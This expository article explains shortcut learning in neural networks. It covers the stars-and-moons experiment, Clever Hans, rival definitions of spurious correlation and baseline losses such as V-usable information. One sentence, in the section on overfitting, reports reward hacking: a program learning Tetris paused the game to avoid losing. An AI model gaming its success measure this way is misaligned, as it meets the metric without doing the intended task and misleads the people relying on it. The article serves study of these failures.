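# Shortcut learning in neural networks: spurious correlations and how large a loss counts as a failure

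## What shortcut learning is

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model gets the right answers on familiar data by relying on something other than what its makers intended. In a common example, an image classifier recognises cows on grass but fails on a cow on a beach, because it relies on the grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together such failures, which researchers had described under many names. It defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks, the public tests on which researchers compare models, but fail under more demanding conditions.

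The intended rule is the mapping from input to label that the task's designers wanted the model to learn. A cue is a property of the input, such as the grass, that predicts the label in the training data but plays no part in the intended rule. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue. A cue is present in the data whether or not the model uses it, so a model trained on a dataset full of cues can still learn no shortcuts.

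### Training, loss and accuracy

Supervised training starts from a collection of examples, each an input paired with its correct label, such as a photograph and the word "cow". A neural network is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given an input, it produces a probability for each possible label. Each setting of the weights is a decision rule, because it fixes an answer for every input the network could receive, including inputs nobody has collected.

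Training needs a measure of error to choose among settings of the network's weights, and the usual one is cross-entropy loss. For a single example, the loss is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.105 when p is 0.9, 0.693 when p is 0.5, and 4.605 when p is 0.01. An optimiser adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss over the training examples. That average depends only on the probabilities the network outputs, not on how it arrived at them.

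Accuracy, the share of examples for which the most probable label is correct, is a cruder measure than loss. A network that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 and one that always gives it 0.99 both have an accuracy of 100%, though their losses are 0.673 and 0.010.

A low training loss may only mean that the network has memorised its examples, so researchers hold some data back as a test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the conditions under which the average error on such a set is a good estimate of the error on further data. The model must not have had access to the test examples, there must be enough of them, and they must be drawn independently from the same fixed distribution as the further data. In ordinary practice the training examples come from that distribution too. The guarantee covers only the average error on data from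 that distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution.

A shifted test set comes from a different distribution than the training data. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives the example of a model that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. The shifts that matter for shortcuts change the link between cue and label, as when the test photographs show cows on beaches.

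### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues designed a small experiment in which they controlled every cue. Each image was a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels with a single star or moon on it, and the training set held 2,000 of each. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore label every training image correctly by shape or by location alone. Each half of the canvas held about as many stars as moons, so a location rule had to combine vertical and horizontal position, since neither predicted the shape by itself.

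They first trained a fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. It had three layers of 1,024 units and went through the data five times. It labelled all the training images correctly and did well on new images with the same layout. Its accuracy fell to 51.0% on 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons placed at random over the whole canvas. Random guessing on 2,000 images gives 50%, give or take about one percentage point, so the score gives no evidence that the network used shape. A rule based only on location would produce this result, since half of the randomly placed stars land in "star" quarters and half of the moons in "moon" quarters.

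A model with chance accuracy can have a much higher loss than one that always gives each label a probability of 0.5. The experimenters report no loss for the shifted images, but a model that put 0.99 probability on whichever label the location suggested would average about 2.31 nats on them, compared with 0.693 for the fifty-fifty model. This gap matters when deciding how large a loss counts as a failure.

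A second network, trained on the same images, was convolutional. It slid the same small filters across the whole picture and averaged their responses before producing a classification. The averaging discards most of the information about where a shape sits, so the design almost rules out a location rule. This network scored 100% on both the training images and the shifted ones. It may have learned shape, but the experiment does not establish that, because the shifted test varied only location. The moons were smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels also separates the two classes, wherever they are on the canvas.

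Nobody could tell from the 4,000 training images alone which rule the experimenters intended, because the shape rule and the location rule give the same answer on every image. If they give it with the same confidence, they also have the same loss on every image, so minimising the average loss cannot distinguish them. A held-out test with the same layout cannot distinguish them either. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that training estimates loss on data from the training distribution, which by definition leaves performance on other distributions open.

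Three of the experimenters conclude in The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account of the work, that there is no reason to expect a network to rely on shape rather than location. The data indeed give no such reason, but the two networks learned different rules from the same data, so something else determined which rule each one learned. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), it could be the architecture, any symmetry built into it, the optimiser, the scale of the initial weights or the moment at which training stops. D'Amour and colleagues found that even training runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance choices, can produce models with different shortcuts.

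### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts using nested sets of decision rules. The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. The next set contains the rules that get the training data right, and the one inside it contains those that also get new data of the same kind right. The innermost set contains the intended rule, which keeps working when the data shift. Shortcuts are the rules that get new data of the same kind right but are not the intended rule.

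Each level has an example from the stars and moons. The entries in this table are deduced from what each rule does, not measured.

| Rule | Training images | New images, same layout | Location randomised | Size randomised | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | half right | half right | half right | half right | solves nothing |
| Look the image up among those already seen, otherwise guess | all right | little better than half | little better than half | little better than half | overfitting |
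| Go by location | all right | all right | half right | all right | shortcut |
| Count white pixels | all right | all right | all right | fails | shortcut |
| Go by shape | all right | all right | all right | all right | intended rule |

A shifted test exposes only shortcuts whose cue it disturbs, so the convolutional network could still be using a shortcut despite its perfect score. The scheme also treats passing as all or nothing, which suits a toy example where location always predicts the class. But cows don't always stand on grass, so a rule that relies on grass gets some training photographs wrong too, and both "solving" the data and "failing" the shifted test become matters of degree.

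### Overfitting, underfitting and gaming the score

Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, though people often confuse the two. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples, in the extreme case by memorising them one by one. *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (2026) recounts that networks can reach zero training error on data with random labels, where there is no rule to find, with only modestly more training time. Such a model performs at chance on new examples, so an ordinary test set reveals the problem.

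A shortcut passes that test because the cue is present in the test images too. Adding examples makes memorising a poorer strategy, but another hundred thousand stars in the same two quarters would leave location exactly as good a predictor as before. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large real datasets usually contain such cues. Usage does not always follow this distinction between shortcuts and overfitting, though. Bell and Wang (2024) note in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that models relying on correlations that break down at test time are often called "overfit" too.

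Underfitting is easier to distinguish from shortcut learning, because a model that is too rigid or has trained too briefly already has a high loss on its training data. Reward hacking exploits a flaw in the measure of success, as when a program meant to learn Tetris paused the game to avoid losing.

Geirhos and colleagues add that a network that learns a shortcut still generalises, but in an unintended direction. For example, a network using the location rule would classify a square in the top right corner as a star.

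### Clever Hans

The best-known precedent is Hans, a horse who appeared before crowds in Germany in the early 1900s with his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, and tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst described his tests of Hans in *Clever Hans* (1911). When Pfungst showed Hans cards with numbers on them, 98% of the horse's answers were right if the questioner knew the number, but only 8% were right if nobody present could see the card. To test addition, two people each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of the same 31 when the total was known.

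Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could still see the questioner, but in only 6% of the 35 in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort does not explain the difference. When the taps reached the right number, questioners unknowingly jerked their heads slightly upward, and Hans used this movement as his cue to stop.

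An earlier round with smaller blinders nearly hid Hans's reliance on a visual signal. In 39 of its 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had managed to peer round the edge, and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see. Counted that way, Hans was right about 53% of the time when he could see no one, which makes it seem that he did not need a visual signal. A shifted test that only partly removes the cue can make a shortcut look like the real ability.

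Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that animal cognition researchers still forget the lesson of Clever Hans, which he takes to be that a person who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the reply. Hans was reading human posture, which counts as a failure only if the goal was a horse that could count.

### Whose intention counts

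Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which rule is the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", so "shortcut" may seem to describe the observer's disappointment rather than anything in the model. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this dependence on the observer with the task of sorting photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. If the goal is to sort birds by their own characteristics, relying on the water in the background is a shortcut. If the goal is to sort them by habitat, the model should use the water, and relying on the bird's features is the shortcut. The photographs and the model could be the same in both cases.

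Defining shortcuts only by their failures does not avoid this problem. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) describes them as spurious rules that hold within the training distribution and fail in "real-world scenarios". This description doesn't mention anyone's intention, but someone still has to choose the scenarios. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers and found that researchers rarely say which distributions a model should generalise to. No rule can work on every distribution, so a critic who chooses the test after seeing the model can always find one it fails and call its rule a shortcut.

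The objection shows that the word needs a stated task. Once the task is stated, the verdict can be tested by experiment, so it isn't a matter of taste. Von Osten claimed that Hans could add, and experiments showed that Hans could not.

A claim that a model has learned a shortcut depends on a description of the task, which a dataset of inputs and labels does not contain. Freiesleben and Zezulka, drawing on earlier work, distinguish a task's description, such as "language translation", from its instantiation in a particular collection of English texts with German versions. To make such a claim, someone must specify which features of the input the answer should rest on, under what changed conditions the rule must still work, and what the right answers are under those conditions. How much extra loss to tolerate is a further choice. Bell and Wang argue that if the standard is human performance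 or the avoidance of harm, someone must also specify which human abilities or what kind of harm.

D'Amour and colleagues also use "contract" for this, meaning an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a purpose-built test can prove false. This sense is wider than the guarantee an ordinary test gives. The contract will nearly always be partial. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, people turn to machine learning for complex problems because they mostly cannot write down the intended solution. For example, anyone can say before the test that moving a cow to a beach must not change the answer, even though nobody can give the full rule for recognising a cow.

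## When a correlation counts as spurious

Researchers can disagree about which correlations in the data are spurious even after the task has been stated. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, meaning that two quantities vary together by chance or because something else affects both. Machine-learning researchers seldom use this definition. It appeared in only 12 of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang examined. More common standards were whether the correlation holds on new data (126 papers), whether it is relevant to the task (104), whether it does harm (80), and whether a person would rely on it (53). Some papers used several of these standards.

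Definitions based on relevance, causation, stability and conditional independence are precise enough to compare using one example, the bird photographs described earlier. Waterbirds mostly appear against water backgrounds and landbirds against land, but the designers want the label to depend on the bird alone.

### Relevance to the task

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a correlation between an input feature and a task's target as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. For example, the correlation between water and the label "waterbird" is spurious because water is not one of the bird's own characteristics.

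Such correlations have two origins. World-induced correlations exist in nature. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so even a perfectly representative collection of photographs would link waterbirds with water. Sampling-induced correlations come from how people gathered the data. The survey's example is a photographer's signature that appears on pictures of waterbirds and never on pictures of landbirds. Collecting more representative photographs would remove this link.

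The strength of a correlation doesn't affect whether it counts as spurious under this definition. The survey criticises an earlier one for leaving out cues that predict the label perfectly, as location did for the stars and moons.

The weakness of the definition is that the relevant features depend on the goal, as in the earlier example of sorting the birds by habitat. They can also depend on which labels are available. Bell and Wang give an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which a picture labelled "tench" shows a person posing with a fish. The available labels include "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant.

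### Causation

On a common view, a correlation is causal if changing one quantity would change the other. Replacing the water behind a duck with a meadow does not turn the duck into a landbird, so the water does not cause the label. The survey traces the correlation to a confounder, or common cause, which here is the bird's characteristics. They determine both where the bird lives and which label it gets.

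The causal definition does not refer to anyone's goal, but a goal can still affect which correlations count as spurious through the way the photographs are labelled. If the labellers went by the visible habitat, replacing the water would change the label, so the background would be a cause of the label.

A non-causal correlation can still be stable and useful. In an example from Bell and Wang, the phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. A model could therefore predict tides reasonably well from how bright the nights are, even though shining a lamp on the sea would not move the tide.

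A rule that accepts only causes of the label also excludes its effects, such as the symptoms of a disease. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested whether this restriction helps models trained on some groups of people or institutions work on others. They used 16 prediction tasks on tables of data, such as predicting who has diabetes. In every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than models that used only causes, on both familiar and new groups. Adding effects of the label, such as high blood pressure in the case of diabetes, also improved accuracy on new groups.

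Some of this advantage probably comes from having more information. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt were confident that only 5 of 7,491 features were causes. But the models restricted to causes lost at least as much accuracy on new groups as the other models did, and they should have lost less if causes were the more stable predictors. In theory, causal prediction protects against arbitrarily large changes in the features. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute this, but they conclude that ordinary tabular data rarely meet the theory's assumptions.

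Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, keep the causal reasoning but do not require features to be causes of the target. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect and trace the paths that make a feature and the target statistically associated. A feature is a shortcut if at least one of these paths exists in training but not where people will use the model.

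Their example is a model trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays from four hospitals. Infection clouds the lungs in any hospital, so cloudiness is not a shortcut feature, even though it is an effect of the disease. Some of the hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others and print their own watermark on the images, so the watermark also predicts the disease. That correlation disappears at a fifth hospital with no watermark. Even a genuine cause of the target would be a shortcut feature if it affected the target only in the training setting.

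In the bird example, whether the water is a shortcut feature depends on where people will use the model. It is one if the new photographs show birds against random backgrounds, but not if they come from the same wetlands and the birds keep to the same habitats. Bellamy and colleagues call their classification informal and give no measure of how much a path may change before it stops counting as the same.

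### Stability between settings

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. They propose looking for evidence of this by comparing training data collected under different conditions, which they call environments. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass depends on where the pictures were taken. The common practice of pooling and shuffling the photographs destroys this evidence.

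In a small numerical model, X₁ is a random quantity with variance σ². The target Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ therefore causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The two environments differ only in σ², which is 10 in one and 20 in the other.

The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments. For X₂ alone, the coefficient is σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. Because this coefficient changes, the correlation between X₂ and Y is spurious under the stability definition.

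X₂ is still a much better predictor than X₁. In the first environment, X₁ alone leaves an average squared error of 10, while the best prediction from both quantities leaves 0.91. Leaving out X₂ reduces the error only if its link to Y breaks badly enough. Arjovsky and colleagues allow for environments in which something fixes X₂ at a million. The predictor that uses both quantities would be wrong by about 909,000 in such an environment.

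In the bird example, the stability definition does not identify the correlation between waterbirds and water as spurious if every collection of photographs has the same proportion of waterbirds over water. The training method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose has the same limit. It is meant to learn an internal description of the input on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the method to text, notes that it depends on the spurious correlations varying between the training environments while the relevant ones stay fixed. The experimenters therefore deliberately varied the strength of the spurious correlations.

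### Conditional independence

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, divide the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the target that the core feature lacks. In deployment, it carries none. In symbols:

- In training, P(y | core, spurious) differs from P(y | core).
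- In deployment, P(y | core, spurious) equals P(y | core).

The task was to predict, from numerical descriptions of a mathematical problem, which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on it. Both algorithms used only the ranking of the candidate solutions. Stretching the scale of the scores without changing their order therefore altered the descriptions but could not affect how well either algorithm did.

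R² (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average) fell from 0.85 on the original problems to 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model that used only descriptions unaffected by stretching scored 0.45 on both. In this experiment, the extra information is irrelevant because of how the algorithms work, regardless of anyone's opinion about the task.

Suppose the bird photographs are blurred, so that the bird's visible features point to the correct label only 90% of the time. In training, the background matches the label 80% of the time, and its mismatches are unrelated to the blur. If the two labels are equally common, a bird that looks like a waterbird is one with probability 0.90. A water background raises that probability to 0.97, and a land background lowers it to 0.69. If the backgrounds in deployment are random, the probability is 0.90 with either background. The background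 therefore meets both conditions and is spurious.

Now suppose the photographs are sharp and the bird's features always determine the label. The background then adds no information beyond those features in training, even if it matches the label every time, so it fails the first condition. Shape likewise determines the label for the stars and moons, so location does not count as spurious, although the fully connected network appears to have relied on it. Read literally, the definition misses cases where a cue and an intended feature both predict the label perfectly.

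The deployment condition is also strict. If the photographs stay blurred and the background matches the label 60% of the time instead of 80%, the background still adds a little information. It therefore fails this condition, even though a model that learned the 80% link would rely on it too much.

### Where the definitions disagree

For four versions of the bird task, this table shows whether the correlation between background and label is spurious under the definitions.

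| Version of the task | Relevance | Causation | Stability | Conditional independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred birds, backgrounds random in deployment | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blurred birds, backgrounds match as often in deployment as in training | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sharp birds, backgrounds always match in training and are random in deployment | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Labels record the habitat in the photograph | no | no | no | no |

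The disagreements matter for judging a model's loss. A background that keeps matching the bird in deployment is irrelevant to the intended rule, but relying on it does not raise the loss. A feature's relevance to that rule determines whether it is a cue, but whether using the cue will raise the loss depends on how stable its correlation with the label is.

### Is every informative word spurious?

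Language makes the question harder, because almost any word can matter in the right sentence. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in tasks meant to test language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their argument has four steps:

1. The meaning of a text comes from combining its parts, and each part alone reveals little about the whole.
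2. A competent reader therefore does not judge a text by one word. "Amazing" can appear in a sarcastic sentence or after a "not".
3. A test of language understanding should measure this competence. If single words predict the labels, a model can score well without combining anything.
4. In such a test, then, no single word should carry any information about the label. With K labels, each should have probability 1/K given any word, and any departure from this is spurious.

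The argument depends most on the third step. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" really is more common in positive film reviews, and that a system built only to sort reviews would benefit from using it. They call the word a "red herring" only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. So in their argument, too, whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task.

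They also explain why real datasets depart from the ideal. Suppose someone collects reviews from a balanced source but, whenever a negative review contains "amazing", discards it with probability r and draws another. Among the collected reviews with that word, the share of positive ones is then 1/(2 − r), which is 0.5 if r is 0 and 0.67 if r is 0.5.

Collecting more reviews in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but does not bring the share back to 0.5. A word that appears with one of two labels 55% of the time is one standard error from an even split after 100 occurrences, and ten after 10,000. Gardner and colleagues applied this kind of test to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They found a very large number of words with detectable links to a label, including "for" and "to".

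Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that a word can be informative without being a threat to a model. He imagines short reviews such as "the pizza was delicious", whose sentiment depends on the verb and the adjective but not on the food. Suppose the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of pizza reviews are positive. "Pizza" then predicts the label, but replacing it with "sushi" in any sentence would not change the sentiment. Other reviewers could easily have the opposite tastes.

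A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose half the positive reviews say "was great" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while half the negative reviews say "was disappointing" and half say "wasn't great". "Great" and "wasn't" each appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, so neither predicts the label alone, but changing either word reverses the sentiment.

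Every word is uninformative only if this balance holds and the food is unrelated to the sentiment. If people say "was great" more often than "wasn't disappointing", some word becomes informative even though no one introduced a bias. Larger vocabularies add more conditions, so nearly every word in real text will be informative. Under Gardner and colleagues' standard, "pizza" and "amazing" therefore have the same status. Eisenstein thinks the difference between them matters, since it is hard to imagine reviewers using "amazing" as a complaint.

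Eisenstein's formal argument distinguishes between a feature being informative about the label and affecting it. To connect this distinction with stability, he must also assume that word frequencies vary between collections of text more than word meanings do. That is plausible for language, but Nastl and Hardt's results are a reason not to assume that non-causal correlations always fail. The objection does not refute the argument about test design, because a dataset in which "amazing" predicts the label does let a model avoid combining words. It does show that informativeness alone cannot identify the correlations that will fail. Eisenstein argues that researchers need knowledge of the task and the language to identify them.

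Later replies questioned whether these correlations should be removed at all. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can still memorise the pairs and fail on "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from these phrases.

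Schwartz and Stanovsky add that people want models to have some knowledge that does not hold in every context. For example, the answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" depends on the year, and in a question about a television series it may be a fictional character. The correlation between the question and any one name is unstable, but a model that had not learned it would have no sensible default answer.

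In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) use two probabilities to separate two kinds of feature that researchers had called spurious. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

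A film director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a model judging sentiment should ignore it. The word "not" often scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, so a model should use it together with the words around it. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, which makes almost every word spurious to some degree. Unlike Gardner and colleagues, they do not conclude that a model's prediction should be independent of each word. When they removed necessary features from a model's internal representation, the model's performance fell significantly.

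The word "not" can legitimately affect the label and also correlate with it spuriously. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words correlate with the contradiction label in sentence pairs written by paid crowdworkers, but not in text produced under more natural conditions. Joshi and colleagues attribute the correlation partly to crowdworkers' habit of writing a contradiction by negating the first sentence.

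### Correlation in the data and reliance in the model

All these definitions concern the data, the task and the settings in which people will use a model, so a correlation can count as spurious even if a particular model doesn't rely on it. Of the two networks trained on the stars and moons, only one failed when location changed. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the training labels) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). Both affect which features a model uses, and networks never learn some spurious correlations.

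Gardner and colleagues therefore tested models separately from the data. They gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it and the 50 with the weakest. The average probability the model gave the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the strongly linked words, depending on the label. For a model trained on a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2.2 points on the one label tested. Gardner and colleagues caution that single-word inputs are unnatural, so the results may not fully reflect how the models treat these words in sentences.

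A more direct test changes only the cue. This works for a director's name, because a model that ignores the name will keep its prediction. But changing "not" should often change the prediction, so testers must instead keep that word and change the words around it, which can introduce other difficulties.

Joshi and colleagues tested the language model RoBERTa-large on pairs of sentences that share most of their words, although the first does not imply the second. The model classified 93.6% of such pairs correctly when they came from the benchmark it had trained on, but only 56.2% when they came from HANS, a set built to expose reliance on shared words. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in the training data, such as certain passives, so the lower score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

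## The losses a model is compared with

Whether a loss of 0.4 nats is good depends on the task, so researchers compare it with the loss of a predictor that uses a known set of information. That set may be only the number of labels, or it may also include how common each label is. It may instead be the cue, the intended feature or the whole input.

### Guessing without the input

The uniform-guess loss is the loss of a predictor that gives each of the K labels a probability of 1/K. It equals ln K on every example, which is 0.693 for 2 labels, 2.303 for 10 and 6.908 for 1,000. It does not depend on which label is correct, so it stays the same on a shifted test set. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a practical guide, recommends checking that an untrained classifier starts at this value.

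The label-prior loss is the lowest average loss for a predictor that ignores the input but knows how common each label is. If label k makes up a share pₖ of the examples, the best such predictor always assigns that label probability pₖ. Its average loss is then −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, the entropy of the labels. This equals ln K if all K labels are equally common and is lower otherwise.

Uniform guessing can be too weak a baseline when one class is much more common than another. Suppose 95% of the scans in a dataset are healthy and 5% show a disease. A predictor that gives these same two probabilities for every scan has an average loss of −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.199 nats. A model with a loss of 0.4 nats does much better than uniform guessing, which has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, but its loss is still twice that of the constant predictor.

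Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, recommend dividing a model's cross-entropy by the label-prior loss. A score above 1 is worse than that of the best predictor that ignores the input, and the model in this example would score about 2. *Kunlun* (2026) uses the same ratio for recommendation systems, where the label records whether a user clicked. The ratio makes losses comparable across datasets with different click rates. For example, a loss of 0.05 is a quarter of the label-prior loss if users click 5% of the time, but 89% of it if they click 1% of the time.

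A model can have a ratio above 1 even if it has learned something about the labels. Suppose two labels are equally common and a model picks the right one 90% of the time, but always gives its choice a probability of 0.9999. Its rare mistakes add so much to the loss that the average is 0.921, well above the 0.693 it would get by predicting the label frequencies. If it gave its choices a probability of 0.9 instead, its loss would be 0.325. Ferrer and Ramos therefore suggest either replacing a model that scores above 1 with the label frequencies or correcting its probabilities to match how often it is right.

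Label frequencies can also change between training and testing. If the scans are split 95 to 5 in training but evenly in the test set, a predictor that always predicts the training frequencies has a loss of 1.524 on the test set. The label-prior loss is only 0.693, because Ferrer and Ramos calculate it from the test set's own frequencies, which were never available to the model.

### The cue, the intended feature and the whole input

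A predictor that sees only the cue does best by assigning each label a probability equal to its frequency among examples with the same cue. The cue-only loss is the average of −ln P(y | cue), where y is the correct label. If two labels are equally common and the cue points to the correct one with agreement rate q, whichever label that is, the cue-only loss is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). This is 0.693 when q is 0.5, 0.500 when q is 0.8, 0.325 when q is 0.9, and 0 when q is 1.

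The formula gives the same value for an agreement rate of 0.2 as for 0.8, because when the cue is usually wrong, a predictor can choose the opposite label. A cue-only loss calculated on a shifted test set is therefore the loss of a predictor that uses the test set's agreement rate. A model that learned the training set's agreement rate can have a much higher loss on the test set.

The intended-feature-only loss is the loss when the predictor sees the intended feature instead of the cue, and the whole-input loss is the loss when it sees everything. We can compare all five losses using the blurred bird photographs from the previous section, in which the bird indicates the correct label 90% of the time and the background does so 80% of the time.

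| Reference loss | What its predictor may use | Formula | Loss for the blurred birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-guess | the number of labels | ln K | 0.693 |
| Label-prior | how common each label is | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ | 0.693 |
| Cue-only | the background | average of −ln P(y given the cue) | 0.500 |
| Intended-feature-only | the bird | average of −ln P(y given the feature) | 0.325 |
| Whole-input | the bird and the background | average of −ln P(y given the input) | 0.252 |

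On a fixed distribution, extra information cannot raise the lowest possible loss, because a predictor can ignore it. The whole-input loss is therefore never higher than the cue-only loss or the intended-feature-only loss. The cue-only loss can be higher than, lower than or equal to the intended-feature-only loss, and for the stars and moons both are 0.

In the bird example, seeing the background as well as the bird lowers the best achievable loss by 0.073 nats. If the backgrounds become random, the cue-only loss rises to 0.693 and the whole-input loss to 0.325, so the background no longer helps. Tanaka and colleagues' definition of a spurious feature can be restated in terms of loss as a gap between the intended-feature-only loss and the whole-input loss that is positive in training and zero in deployment.

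### Usable information

These formulas require the true probability of each label given the input. Ferrer and Ramos point out that nobody knows the true distribution except in simulations. For real photographs or sentences, researchers have to train a model and measure its loss, and the result depends on what that kind of model can learn.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this dependence into the definition. They first choose a class of predictors, V, such as every function that a certain network can compute with some setting of its weights. V-usable information is the best loss in that class without the input minus the best loss in that class with it:

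- H_V(Y) is the lowest average of −ln f[∅](y) for any predictor f in V, where ∅ is an empty input.
- H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −ln f[x](y) for any f in V, where x is the actual input.
- I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is the usable information.

The class must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance: if one predictor in the class can output certain probabilities for some input, the class must also contain a predictor that outputs them for every input. Usable information is therefore never negative, because the best predictor in the class does at least as well as the best one that ignores the input.

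Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of the class with encrypted messages. Encryption removes no information in the usual mathematical sense, because someone with unlimited computing power could undo it. But a language model that cannot break the code has almost no usable information about the messages' content. Decrypting them creates usable information without adding to that content.

The location cue in the stars and moons shows the same effect, since neither horizontal nor vertical position alone predicts the label. A linear predictor can only add weighted versions of the two positions, so it does no better than giving each shape a probability of 0.5. The cue-only loss is about 0.693 for linear predictors and 0 for networks that can combine the positions nonlinearly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that data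 can contain a lot of information about a label in a form that linear predictors cannot use.

Enlarging the class of predictors can only lower the best loss or leave it unchanged. If the class contains every possible function, the whole-input loss is the one that *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) attributes to an "ideal observer". Any class used in practice may do worse, so a statement about the best achievable loss should specify both the data distribution and the class of predictors.

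### Estimating it with two models

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate usable information by training two copies of the same model. The first trains on the inputs with their labels. The second trains on the same labels with every input replaced by an empty string, so it can learn only the label frequencies. The estimate is the second model's average loss on held-out examples minus the first's. They report it in bits, where one bit is 0.693 nats.

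Overfitting distorts the estimate of usable information. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on the sentence pairs of SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the tenth pass, the estimate had reached its lowest point for every model, but accuracy on the test set had fallen only slightly, because the models began giving the correct labels lower probabilities long before they started choosing wrong ones.

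Too few examples can also cause error. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on this error. The limit shrinks as the number of examples, N, grows, and is looser for more flexible classes. One of its terms is 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N), where B is a bound on the size of the log-probabilities and 1 − 2δ is the level of confidence. With 10,000 examples, probabilities that never fall below 0.01 and 90% confidence, this term alone is 0.23 nats. The actual error may be far smaller, but at this sample size the limit is too loose to confirm small differences.

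The same two models give each example a score called pointwise V-information, log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y), where g′ receives the input and g does not. A negative score means that g′ assigned the correct label a lower probability than g did. Individual scores can be negative even though their average over the whole distribution cannot, because the best predictor minimises the average loss and may do badly on unusual examples.

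A wrong label is one possible reason. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, "Cynthia chewed." was labelled "ungrammatical" and scored −3.51 bits, meaning that the model that saw the sentence gave this label about one-eleventh of the probability given by the model that did not. Ethayarajh and colleagues think the label may be a mistake, because "chew" does not always need an object.

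A model can predict the correct label and still get a negative score. For example, if the correct label has a frequency of 95% and the model that sees the input gives it a probability of 0.9, the score is slightly negative.

### What the input adds beyond a cue

Comparing the usable information in two parts of the input does not show what one adds to the other. In the blurred-bird example, the background alone provides 0.193 nats and the bird alone provides 0.368. Giving the background to a predictor that already sees the bird lowers its loss by 0.073 nats, even though subtracting the bird's figure from the background's gives −0.175.

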